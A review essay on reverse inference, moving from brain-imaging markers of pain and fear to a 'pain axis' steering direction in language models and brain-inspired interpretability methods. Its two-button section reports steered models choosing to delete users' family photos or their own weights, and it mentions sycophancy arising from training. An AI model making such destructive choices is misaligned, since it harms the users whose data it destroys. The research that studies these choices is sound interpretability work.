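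*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports that, in 90–100% of participants across four studies, the signature distinguished pain from harmless warmth, waiting for pain, remembering pain and looking at distressing images related to social rejection. It also followed people's reports of pain more closely than it followed the strength of the stimulus, and an opioid painkiller substantially reduced the signature's response.

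This is much better evidence than activity in the pain matrix alone. But none of those comparisons included a sudden, unpleasant bodily sensation other than pain, so the signature might also respond to one. The original studies also did not separate the intensity of pain from its unpleasantness, and people's ratings of the two typically correlate above 0.9.

López-Solà, Pujol and colleagues (2022), in *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*, later extended the evidence to people with knee osteoarthritis, which makes it less likely that the signature works only for brief pain in a laboratory. But *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing pain signatures could not predict how much people grimaced. A new signature trained to predict facial expression had little or no overlap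 with them. *Distinct Brain Systems* found that when people changed how much something hurt by thinking about it differently, the effect depended on another brain system. The signature therefore seems to measure one component of pain, and a low reading would not show that someone is free of pain.

### How weak reverse inference can be

Concluding from brain activity that someone is in a particular mental state is an example of reverse inference. Russell Poldrack's 2006 criticism made the problem widely known. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* sets out the logic using Bayes' theorem, which for pain gives:

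P(pain | active) = P(active | pain) × P(pain) / P(active)

The left side is the probability that someone is in pain, given that the region is active. P(active | pain) is how often the region is active when people are in pain. P(pain) is the probability of pain before anyone looks at the scan, and P(active) is how often the region is active overall.

Suppose a region is active in 90% of cases where people are in pain. The table uses invented numbers to show how the conclusion depends on how often the region is active when people are not in pain.

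| How often the region is active without pain | Probability of pain if 10% of people are in pain | Probability of pain if 50% are in pain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 95% |
| 40% | 20% | 69% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

In the middle row, 10% of people are in pain. Out of 1,000 scans, the region would be active in 90 scans of people in pain and 360 scans of people who are not. Someone who read every active scan as pain would be wrong four times out of five. In the bottom row, the activity provides no information.

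More evidence that a region responds to pain hardly raises the probability that activity there indicates pain. If the region were active in 100% of painful cases instead of 90%, the probability in the middle row would rise only from 20% to 22%. If it were active in 5% of painless cases instead of 40%, the probability would rise to 67%. Much of the early support for the pain matrix came from showing that its regions respond to pain, while the experiments with sounds, lights and touch tested whether they also respond without it.

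*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* also points out that P(pain) depends on the task. If someone holds a hot probe against a volunteer's arm, pain is likely whatever the scan looks like. If the volunteer is excluded from a game, physical pain is unlikely to begin with, and activity in a region that responds to many things is weak evidence that rejection causes it.

Another failed inference concerned the anterior cingulate. Early experiments found that it was more active when a task involved conflict, such as competing responses. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts that many papers then took activity there as evidence of conflict. Later work showed that physical or mental effort also activates the region, even without conflict. The paper argues that some researchers overreacted by rejecting all reverse inference. The top row of the table supports that argument,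 because activity that rarely occurs without pain can be good evidence of pain.

One remedy is to compare many kinds of experiment. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* trains models on data from many studies to infer the mental process from brain activity, accounting for regions that are active in many tasks. The result still depends on which studies are included. If they included hundreds of experiments on pain and almost none on startling sounds, the insula would look more specific to pain than it is. A probe's AUROC likewise depends on which negative examples the researcher chooses.

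### The amygdala and fear

Activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, does not show that someone is afraid. The amygdala became widely known as the brain's fear centre, and pictures of frightened faces reliably activate it in people, but learning, surprise and attention activate it too. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 guide to another brain-imaging method, uses it as a standard example of why reverse inference, which means inferring a mental state from brain activity, fails.

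Recordings from animals also cast doubt on the fear label. In studies reviewed by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, many amygdala neurons respond in the same direction to rewarding and unpleasant events. The responses are stronger when the event is unexpected, and they correlate with behavioural signs of arousal. These neurons look more like a source of motivational salience than of fear. A comparison between frightened and neutral faces could not distinguish the two.

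Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments on rats helped establish the link with fear, later raised a different objection. In those experiments, rats learned to freeze at a tone that had come before a shock. LeDoux argued that the results show how the brain detects threats and produces defensive reactions, which can happen without a conscious feeling of fear. On this view, even a signal that rose only in response to threats would be wrongly labeled "fear" without separate evidence about what the animal felt.

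## Is the "pain axis" about pain, harm or consequence?

The pain matrix lost much of its credibility as a sign of pain once researchers also tested sounds, lights and harmless touch. A similar question now applies to the "pain axis", a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported in September 2026. Steering with it leads some models to choose destructive actions. The third version of *The Pain Axis*, from 31 October, adds many controls, but the name is still open to dispute. The direction might represent pain, or harm to whoever is about to speak, or it might make destructive consequences harder to ignore.

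### The pain sentences and their controls

Tagliabue and colleagues built the pain direction from 200 sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain in a broad sense: bodily pain, grief, humiliation, having to act against one's values, and repeated confusion or failure. The other five are controls, which cover threats that have not yet caused harm, negative emotions such as anger and disgust, bad states of the world, harmless sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and neutral statements. The direction is the difference in means between the pain sentences and all the controls.

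The 25 models come from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and have 2 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, the direction separated pain from the controls with a held-out AUROC of at least 0.85, for both freely worded and templated sentences. Small models did about as well as large ones, and base models about as well as chat models, so the researchers think the direction forms during pretraining.

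### Why the similarity to fear depends on the baseline

The first evidence that the direction was specific to pain, rather than to distress in general, was its low cosine similarity with directions for fear and negative emotion. But the researchers had measured the pain direction relative to the pooled controls, which include fear and negative emotion, and the other directions relative to neutral text. The third version of the paper also reports the cosines with a shared baseline for all the directions.

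| Baseline | Cosine with fear | Cosine with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled controls for pain, neutral text for the others | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neutral text for all | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Pooled controls for all | 0.08 | 0.14 |

An invented example shows how the baseline can have this effect. Suppose that pain, fear, negative emotion and bad events each contain one unit of general distress and one unit of a component of their own, at right angles to all the others. Harmless sensations have only a component of their own. Measured from neutral text, pain and fear have a cosine of 0.50. Three of the five control groups are distressing, so the average of the five contains 0.6 units of distress. Subtracting that average leaves the pain direction with only 0.4 units of distress and a small negative amount of fear's own component. The cosine falls to 0.12, although nothing in the network has changed.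 The exact match with the reported figure is a coincidence, since the real method also removes components of variation.

The higher similarity between pain and fear is based on everything that sets the two kinds of text apart from neutral text. The lower one is based only on what remains of pain after subtracting the controls, so neither is the true similarity. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that pain shares a large component with other aversive states but also has a remainder of its own. They steer with that remainder, so the dispute is mostly about what it represents.

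The pain axis could represent harm that has already happened to the speaker, which the pain sentences have in common and the fear sentences lack. To test this, the researchers wrote sentences about injuries that explicitly cause no pain. Pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the average of the original set, while the painless-injury sentences ranged from −0.4 to 0.3. The painless-injury sentences still scored above every control without an injury, so the direction responds slightly to injury but much more to felt pain. The result also counts against the interpretation that the axis tracks how much is at stake, which the researchers do not discuss, because a wound can be just as dangerous when it doesn't hurt.

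The direction makes "hurt", "shame", "guilt" and "worthless" more likely and makes both "calm" and "fear" less likely. This also suggests that it doesn't track intensity or danger, because a direction for either should put "calm" and "fear" at opposite ends.

Steering models with the direction on neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, moved their text from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and finally to repetition or nonsense. Words like "pain" and "hurt" appeared in only 9.9% of chat models' replies and 0.8% of base models' replies. The theme of failure is reminiscent of the punishment vector in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, but *The Pain Axis* does not compare the two directions.

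### The dispute over word associations

Barenholtz argues that much of this evidence could come from which words tend to occur together. Averaged word vectors had an AUROC of 0.85–0.88 on the pain sentences and also reproduced how the cosines with fear and negative emotion change with the baseline. An earlier independent review of the pain data had concluded that the separation was not lexical after simpler keyword methods reached at most 0.73, but Barenholtz's result shows that this conclusion was premature.

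The word vectors did worse on some tests. They separated pain from intense positive experiences with an AUROC of 0.66–0.71, whereas the language models separated the two in every case. Tagliabue and colleagues replied with further comparisons. The last three rows of the table are in standard deviations.

| | Language models | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions from free and templated sentences | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
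| Harm to the model minus the user's suffering | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |
| First-person pain | 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Third-person pain | −0.07 | 0.29 to 1.15 |

This is a good answer to the claim that averaged word vectors explain the whole result. The researchers also make the stronger claim that statistical correlations between words alone cannot account for these properties, but their test does not show this. Barenholtz treats averaged vectors as a lower bound on what word associations can do, because a language model can also learn associations that depend on context. For example, a model that had learned how people usually respond to insults could distinguish an insult from a complaint about a migraine without representing either as its own pain.

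### Who the harm is aimed at

To find out whether the direction depends on who is being hurt, Tagliabue and colleagues used 420 short conversations. In 220 of them the user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it, rejecting its work or threatening to shut it down. In 100 the user was suffering, and another 100 were ordinary requests or chat. The researchers read the activations just before the reply and later added 60 kind messages to the model. The averages, in standard deviations, were:

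| Conversation | Pain axis | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| User's suffering | −0.60 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Kindness to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 |
| Ordinary conversation | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

Conversations with users in physical pain, for example from a kidney stone or a broken arm, had the lowest pain-axis reading of the 21 kinds of conversation, at −1.43. The researchers conclude from the gap between the first two rows that the direction concerns the system's own situation, which is one necessary condition for a pain-like state.

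The same readings are hard to explain if the direction tracks stakes, because a person with a kidney stone has more at stake than someone making small talk. Stakes for the model are no better an explanation, because gaslighting scored 0.85 and shutdown threats only 0.23. The shutdown threats scored high on fear, at 0.70.

The kind messages were a control for whether the direction simply responds to sentences about "you". They scored 0.32 above ordinary conversation, well below the 0.78 for harmful messages. If we split these responses as for the maze vectors, the unsigned part is (0.32 + 0.78)/2 = 0.55 and the signed part is (0.32 − 0.78)/2 = −0.23. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, more than half of the response to harm could come from something that kindness and cruelty share, such as being the subject of the conversation.

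However, the size of the unsigned part depends on what counts as neutral. Two of the ordinary categories, philosophical musings and creative requests, scored −0.04 and −0.08, about the same as the kind messages. With those two as the baseline, the unsigned part falls to about 0.26, while the signed part stays at −0.23. Testing dull and momentous messages, both pleasant and unpleasant and all addressed to the model, would give a better estimate.

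In another control, the researchers kept the abusive wording of 60 hostile messages but had users aim it at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". This cut the readings' rise above ordinary conversation by about half. Some of that drop may have come from the user now seeming to suffer, but it shows that the direction responds to more than abusive words.

The direction may not follow the model's own identity, however. When the researchers gave every line to the assistant and read the activations where the user was about to reply, harm to the user scored 0.46, almost the same as harm to the assistant had scored earlier. Whether the model was playing Marie Curie or a talking teapot also made little difference. When they presented each scenario as a line in a book the user was writing, the gap between harm and suffering shrank to a median of 22% of its usual size. They think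 the direction may track whoever is about to speak, but say the tests do not establish this.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front*, by Emilio Ferrara, reports a stricter comparison, in which the same 20 insults and threats were addressed to the assistant, a coworker or the user. At late layers of three models, insults and threats aimed at the assistant raised the reading by 4.1 to 9.7 standard deviations over neutral requests. The same words aimed at a coworker or the user raised it more.

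When Ferrara rebuilt the direction separately for each layer, the order of the scores changed at other layers. Harm to the assistant scored highest at 15 of 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B, mostly early ones, but at only 3 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. At the last layer, harm to others scored higher than harm to the assistant in every model. The original comparison was between hostility towards the model and illness and grief in the user, so both the kind of harm and its target differed. "Harm to the model" is therefore an accurate label only for some layers and some kinds of text.

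### The two-button experiment

The best-known part of *The Pain Axis* tests what models do when researchers steer them with the direction. Tagliabue and colleagues modeled this test on studies in which injured animals choose food or water containing painkillers. They first fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop giving automatic denials when asked about their states. They then gave each model a conversation and two buttons with arbitrary names, such as "violet" and "yellow", and required it to press one.

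In one version, the first button relieved the model's pain but permanently deleted the user's poems and photos of their children. The second button did nothing. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter model never pressed the first button. When steered with the pain direction, it pressed that button in 54.7% of trials, compared with 15.3% when steered with random directions of the same length.

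Relief did not explain these choices. When pressing the button caused only the deletion, with no promise of relief, the model pressed it more often, in 75% of trials. When relief had no downside, the model pressed the relief button in only 56% of trials, compared with 86% without steering.

Another experiment compared a relief button that switched the steering off with a fake one that changed nothing. Models were much more likely to press again after the fake button than after the real one, as expected if they were still seeking relief. But the difference was nearly as large with random directions (52 percentage points) as with the pain direction (58 points). Repeated pressing therefore seems to depend on whether any steering is active, not on whether the steering is painful.

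Others independently examined the first version of the experiment. According to *The Pain Axis*, a replication by Allchin, Allchin and Allchin in September 2026 also found that the choices did not depend on relief. The paper lists two further reanalyses, one of which is the review with the keyword test. Neither the paper nor Barenholtz credits any of these projects with proposing that the direction tracks salience or consequences.

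### Three explanations for the harmful choices

If the model isn't seeking relief, steering might make it favour options where something happens over options where nothing does. It might make the harmful option more salient, so that the model names it. Or it might disrupt choice in general, so that the model's answers no longer depend on information about the buttons. Tagliabue and colleagues test the first explanation directly and reject it. They don't propose salience as an explanation, but many of their controls are relevant to it.

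These are the results for some of the choices offered to the 32-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the percentage of trials in which it chose the first option.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
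| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Make its next answer worse or do nothing | 0 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| Send a false answer or an accurate one | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The steered model chose to turn on a desk lamp, or to send the user a sincere compliment, less often than the unsteered model did. This is good evidence against the idea that steering makes the model favor eventful options, but weaker evidence against the idea that it makes the model favor consequential ones, since neither a lamp nor a compliment changes much. None of the button pairs in the paper offers a large benefit without a drawback, such as recovering photos the user thought they had lost. If the direction makes important consequences stand out, steering should also make the model choose that kind of button more often.

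One button in this pair deletes photos and the other deletes a spam folder. Across both button orders, the model chose the photos 94% of the time. A preference for deletion or for events can't explain this, because both buttons delete something. General disruption can't easily explain it either, because a model choosing at random would pick the photos half the time. If the two orders were equally common, the model chose the photos at least 88% of the time in each, so a habit of picking the first button can't explain the result. But the photos are worth more than the spam, so the pair doesn't show whether the model is drawn to harm or to whatever matters most.

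The researchers also steered the same model with 100 random directions of equal length. On four pairs without a promise of relief, the typical random direction led to the harmful choice in 5–21% of trials, compared with 76–94% for the pain direction. At most 5 of the 100 matched the pain direction on any pair. This is strong evidence against general disruption as the explanation for those choices.

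The effect is weaker with the five original pairs, which include a promise of relief. The model chose harm in 44% of trials with the pain direction and 22% with the median random one, and 22 of the 100 random directions led it to choose harm at least as often as the pain direction did. Disruption may therefore explain much of the original effect. Directions of equal length don't always disturb a model equally, as Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2. In Ferrara's smaller models, random directions had to be between 0.94 and 1.31 times as long as the pain direction to disturb the output equally, so this problem is probably modest.

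The 32-billion-parameter model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly when steered with the pain direction and 137 without steering. It also got 99.6% of simple two-option questions right while steered. It could therefore still understand a question and name an answer, which weakens the explanation that it made harmful choices because steering disrupted its general abilities. The 72-billion-parameter model's score on the simple questions fell from 100% to 76.5% with steering, so its harmful choices are harder to interpret.

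The factual test misses at least some of the disturbance that affects these choices, a limitation the researchers do not mention. A random direction also left the model with 138 correct answers, yet random directions made it delete photos in 13% of trials.

Steering with fear produced no more harmful choices than steering with random directions. This weakens the idea that any strong negative state increases harmful choices, as well as one version of the salience explanation, in which a general sense of urgency or danger makes harmful options stand out.

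Sadness had only a small effect on deleting the photos when the alternative was turning on the lamp, but a much larger effect when the alternative was doing nothing or deleting spam. Ferrara reran these pairs and found a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-32B without the special fine-tuning deleted the photos instead of turning on the lamp in 80.2% of trials with pain and 29.2% with sadness. When the alternative was a button that did nothing, the rates were almost equal, at 56.2% and 55.9%. So the effect is specific to pain only with some alternatives, and it doesn't require the fine-tuning.

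At half the usual steering strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At the usual strength, the model deleted the photos instead of doing nothing in 95% of trials when the delete button came first. The average over both orders was 75%, so the rate must have been about 55% when it came second. At one and a half times the usual strength, the effect of order reversed: the rate was 40% when the delete button came first and 71% when it came second.

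In Ferrara's rerun of a pair of buttons that promised relief, the model without fine-tuning deleted the photos in 92.1% of trials when the button that deleted them came first, but in only 15.8% when it came second. An effect of salience should grow with strength or level off, not change with the order of the buttons, so this result favours disruption, at least at high strengths. The researchers say their usual strength is near the upper limit for coherent choices.

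**Other kinds of harm.** The steered model almost never lied to the user, and it agreed with false claims less often than when steered with random directions. This counts against a general preference for doing wrong. Salience fits better, because losing family photos is more striking than getting a wrong answer. The intermediate results also fit salience, since the model made its next answer worse in 21% of trials but deleted its own weights in 75% when the alternative was to do nothing. However, the options it chose most often also contain the word "delete", which might explain the result. A test could vary the number of photos from one to a thousand, which would change the consequences while hardly changing the words.

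### Does the question make any difference?

For four pairs of buttons, each with one harmful and one harmless option, Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. The unsteered model always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. The steered 32-billion-parameter model named the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse.

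To see what this means, let E be how good the model judges the harmful outcome to be compared with the harmless one. Let a be a pull towards the harmful button that does not depend on the question. The model's tendency to name the harmful button is then:

E + a, if the question is which button is better

−E + a, if the question is which button is worse

E is normally strongly negative, so the model gives opposite answers. If the model came to prefer harm, E would be positive and, unless a was large, the model would reverse its normal answers. The steered model never reversed them. It can name the harmful button both times only if a is greater than the size of E.

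Steering could bring this about by increasing a, which is the salience explanation in this simple model. It could also reduce the size of E. The researchers favour something like the second explanation, suggesting that steering reduces the weight a model gives to consequences. But that alone would not explain the spam result. If E shrank to zero and a was also zero, the model would choose the photos half the time, not 94%, so some extra pull towards the harmful button seems necessary.

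That pull might not come from importance. Steering adds themes of shame and failure to the activations, which might make the model more likely to name a button whose description has a similar tone. Including a button with a very good outcome would again help tell these explanations apart, because steering should make the model name that button more often only if the pull comes from importance.

The order of the buttons could also produce the 52%. If the steered model always named the first button and the harmful one came first half the time, it would name the harmful button for both questions on about half the prompts and would never reverse its normal answers. Separate results for each order would show whether this happened.

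### Hidden valence gives a different pattern

Experiments on good and bad states show how a signed signal behaves when the question changes. Berg and Kaiser had models describe two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the same text through the model again, steering with a direction for positive or negative states only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone.

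The visible words were identical in every condition. Only the KV cache differed, which is the information a model stores about earlier tokens for later ones to use. If p_S is the probability of naming the zone with steering and p_U the probability of naming the other, the measure is:

m = log p_S − log p_U

In five of seven models, m rose as the hidden steering became more positive. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in those models. By contrast, the steered button model named the harmful button for both questions.

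Berg and Kaiser also took half the difference between the effects in the two versions. In the simple model above, this is [(E + a) − (−E + a)]/2 = E, so a, the pull that doesn't depend on the question, cancels out. On this measure, the valence direction had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. Half the sum of the effects would give a. Doing both calculations on the button probabilities would show how much of the pain direction's effect comes from E and how much from a.

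The hidden signal does not seem specific to the model. Steering the passages changed the model's own choice by about the same amount whether they described a visit by the model or by someone called Maya. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly attaches a value to the zone.

In another experiment, they gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that would clear an unexplained adjustment to its internal state. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns with strong negative steering, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4–5% for positive steering. Tagliabue and colleagues tested the pain direction in the same set-up, and the model removed it on only 2–5% of turns, less often than it removed random directions (7–9%). The runs were separate, so the rates are not strictly comparable.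 Still, the pain direction does not seem to work like ordinary negative valence, and the researchers suggest the model's response may resemble the passivity of animals that cannot escape pain.

### What happens without steering

All the harmful choices came from adding the direction artificially. To test whether the direction has similar effects when it is active naturally, Tagliabue and colleagues used 140 conversations in which the user insulted, gaslit or dismissed the model. They then offered the model the button that deleted the user's photos. It chose the button in none of 560 trials, although such conversations raise the reading on the pain axis. The researchers note that a less extreme option might have given a different result.

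The researchers also removed the direction from the models' weights and gave them 100 hostile conversations. In 24 of 25 models, the replies were essentially unchanged. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which took the hostility as a joke in 26 replies after they removed both versions of the pain direction, and in none without the removal.

The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the direction is unused, because the models showed little distress to begin with. It is also weak evidence about whether the direction tracks importance, since a signal of importance might affect how carefully a model weighs two options without changing how it responds to an insult. A more informative test would be to remove the direction and, without any steering, give the model a choice between deleting photos and deleting spam. If the model uses the direction to track what is at stake, it should make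 more mistakes.

### Models do not report the injected state

Ferrara steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B with the pain direction while they answered neutral questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The options included pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. The two smaller models almost never named it, and never more often than their altered answers alone would explain.

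Information about the steering was still present when the models answered. A probe could tell pain steering from sadness steering with at least 98% accuracy, and after a little training, models from both families could report the steering correctly. Keeping the direction active during the question barely helped. At about the steering strength used in the button experiment, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports.

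Because these reports are missing, self-reports can't confirm the "pain" label. The direction could still represent pain rather than salience, since these models may have no way to put such a state into words. The label isn't obvious to an outside reader either. Ferrara asked unsteered models to name the emotion in answers written under strong pain steering. They chose pain for 15% to 79% of the answers, depending on the model, and in the Qwen models they chose sadness for 19% to 73%.

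## Do categories from brain science fit language model internals?

Researchers have carried many terms over from the study of brains to language models, including "pain", concept cells, number neurons, cognitive maps and the global workspace. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested four such parallels in 17 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. None of the four is about salience, but the measurement problems they found would also affect a search for it.

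### Four parallels under stricter controls

| Idea from brain science | Test in the models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept cells: neurons that respond to one person or thing in many forms | Steer with a direction for a concept, such as Paris | Works in all 17 models, with no clear link to model size |
| Number neurons: neurons that respond most to one quantity | Find neurons whose activity depends on a number in the text | Present in all 17, but their apparent shape depends on how one selects them |
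| Double dissociation: damage in one place harms one ability, and damage elsewhere harms another | Switch off neurons selective for Chinese or for English | Both halves hold in 5 of 17 |
| Cognitive maps: neurons that track location | Predict a city's latitude and longitude from activations | Works in all 17 |

For the steering test, the researchers built difference-in-means vectors for concepts such as Paris, with neutral sentences as the baseline. They added the Paris vector to neutral prompts and measured how much more likely words about Paris became, compared with words about Tokyo. The raw vectors were between 12% and 27% as long as a typical activation, depending on the model, so adding them did not change every model's activations by the same proportion. With these raw vectors, larger Qwen3 models seemed steadily easier to steer. To make the models comparable, the researchers scaled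 each vector to a fixed fraction, c, of the activation's length.

The choice of layer could also create a trend, such as an apparent collapse in larger models. Two-thirds of the way through each model, with c set to 1, the share of concepts that passed all the controls was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one. When the researchers chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on others, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

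Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had claimed that steerability emerges with size, so this part of the audit shows what can go wrong. It also doesn't settle the true trend. The corrected effects for the five models were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, and the slope of a straight line fitted to such scattered points is uncertain by about ±4 per doubling of model size. The researchers report a much narrower range, −0.11 to 0.73, because they resampled the concepts but kept the five models fixed.

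The evidence for the comparison with concept cells was weaker than the evidence for steering. Forcing the most selective single neuron to a high value damaged the text instead of bringing up the concept. In one representative model, the selectivity of such neurons also fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 on new examples.

For numbers, the result depended on how the researchers picked the neurons. In animals, a number neuron might respond most to five and less to four and six, a bell-shaped response. When the researchers ranked a model's neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rose or fell, because a bell-shaped response has little linear correlation with the number. When they used a ranking that allowed for curves, they found bell-shaped neurons in every model. A search based on linear correlation would likewise miss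 a neuron that tracks salience, since its response to valence would be U-shaped.

The language result depended on how the researchers ranked neurons, because a neuron can fire strongly for a language while contributing little to what the model writes in it. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect on the model's predictions, switching off the top Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the top English neurons reliably harmed English more in only five. When they instead ranked neurons in nine of the models by how strongly the neurons fired for each language, each effect held in seven.

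The world map passed every check. Probes explained 43–68% of the variance in the latitudes and longitudes of 45 cities, compared with almost none when the researchers shuffled the coordinates. Wu and colleagues point out that this test involved no steering and no selection of neurons, so it had fewer ways to go wrong. It is also the least demanding comparison with the brain, because it shows only that a city's name carries information about its location, not that the model uses this information as an animal uses a map. Shuffling rules out chance, but ordinary word associations could still account for much of the map.

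### Borrowing the methods

Independent component analysis separates mixed signals into their sources, such as individual voices recorded by several microphones. Brain researchers apply it to scans to find regions that are active together. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied it to neuron outputs in three models. They extracted ten template networks for each model using one set of texts, then used other texts to look for networks that overlapped with a template by more than 20%.

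Liu and colleagues' counts for news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. That may be right, but they could give the same explanation if the networks in larger models didn't recur.

The researchers also switched off key networks, which typically contained fewer than 2% of the neurons, and the models performed much worse. This is good evidence that some of the networks matter to the models. The researchers also conclude that the networks are similar to those in the human brain. Their evidence is that groups of neurons recur across different texts, but one would expect this in almost any large system that does several kinds of work.

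In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow methods from brain mapping but say they make no biological claims. They treat attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as if they were brain regions. They use the weights alone to calculate structural connectivity, which is how strongly an earlier head's output can feed into a later head. Functional connectivity is how closely the sizes of two heads' outputs correlate across a large body of text.

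All the heads read from the residual stream, so the activity of two heads can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Brain imaging has a similar problem with signals that affect the whole brain, and Li and colleagues adapted a standard correction for it. They removed the part of each head's activity predictable from the length of the residual stream's activation vector.

The researchers then tested the method on a known structure, the groups of four heads that share some weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Correlation strength averaged 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in different groups at the same layer. A clustering algorithm with no information about the groups placed 79.5% of heads with the majority of their group, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled the groups. Even in this test, "functional connectivity" means only correlation, though the name suggests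 a connection.

### Borrowing the categories

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, borrow much more of the vocabulary of brain science. They group sparse autoencoder features into 270 "parcels", a term for distinct areas of the brain, based on how the features respond to tasks. They assign each parcel a cognitive function and arrange the resulting abilities in four levels, called perception, representation, abstraction and application.

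The parcels are more than arbitrary groups. Their descriptions were better than random clusters or keywords at predicting which new texts would activate the parcels. Suppressing the parcels linked to an ability also lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did.

The four levels have weaker support. The researchers chose them in advance, based on a scheme for classifying cognitive complexity, then found that parcels assigned to a level usually resembled that level's description more than the others. Another set of levels might have passed the same test. The researchers' training experiments are better evidence. In Pythia models, training on simple retrieval improved two-step reasoning more than the same amount of extra training on reasoning did.

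Sun and colleagues also call hallucination, bias, refusal failure and sycophancy "pathologies". In medicine, a pathology is a departure from healthy function. A model may flatter its users because its training rewarded flattery, in which case nothing has malfunctioned. The researchers say they do not imply biological equivalence, but the word still encourages readers to look for a damaged part.

### How the Jacobian lens works

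The most developed comparison between a language model and a theory of the brain uses global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processors can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, describes something similar in Claude models.

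People can usually describe what they are conscious of, so the researchers started by looking for representations that make a model likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

1. Take an activation at one layer, and calculate how a tiny change in each of its entries would change the model's final activations at that token and at later ones. The resulting table is a Jacobian.
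2. Average these tables over many tokens and 1,000 prompts. This gives one table, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply a new activation, h, by J, then apply the model's usual final step.

As a formula:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling, W_U is the table that converts final activations into logits, and softmax converts logits into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

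The averaging separates a general tendency to output a word from an effect specific to one context. Suppose increasing one entry raises the logit of "dog" by 1 in each of three contexts. Increasing another raises it by 3 in a story about pets and lowers it by 1.5 in each of the other two. The averages are 1 and 0, so only the first entry counts towards "dog". The lens therefore doesn't measure output sensitivity, which depends on the current context.

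Each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. "J-space" is everything one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually 25 at most. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. They used the lens to find "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model wrote neither.

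### What happens when researchers change a concept

The main experiment swaps two concepts inside the model while it answers questions about a Spanish passage that never mentions its language. If an activation contains 5 units of the "Spanish" vector and 1 unit of the "French" one, the researchers change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation alone.

| Task | Result of the swap |
|---|---|
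| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | The model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | The answer stays correct |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of question on essentially every trial and had little effect on the others. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all four tasks, so its presence did not show that the model was using it.

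Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readings. For example, a model must track how many characters it has written to break lines at the right width. Number words were almost absent from the readings while Claude was only continuing a passage, but appeared when the researchers asked for the count. A concept's presence in J-space is therefore a poor measure of how much it matters to the output.

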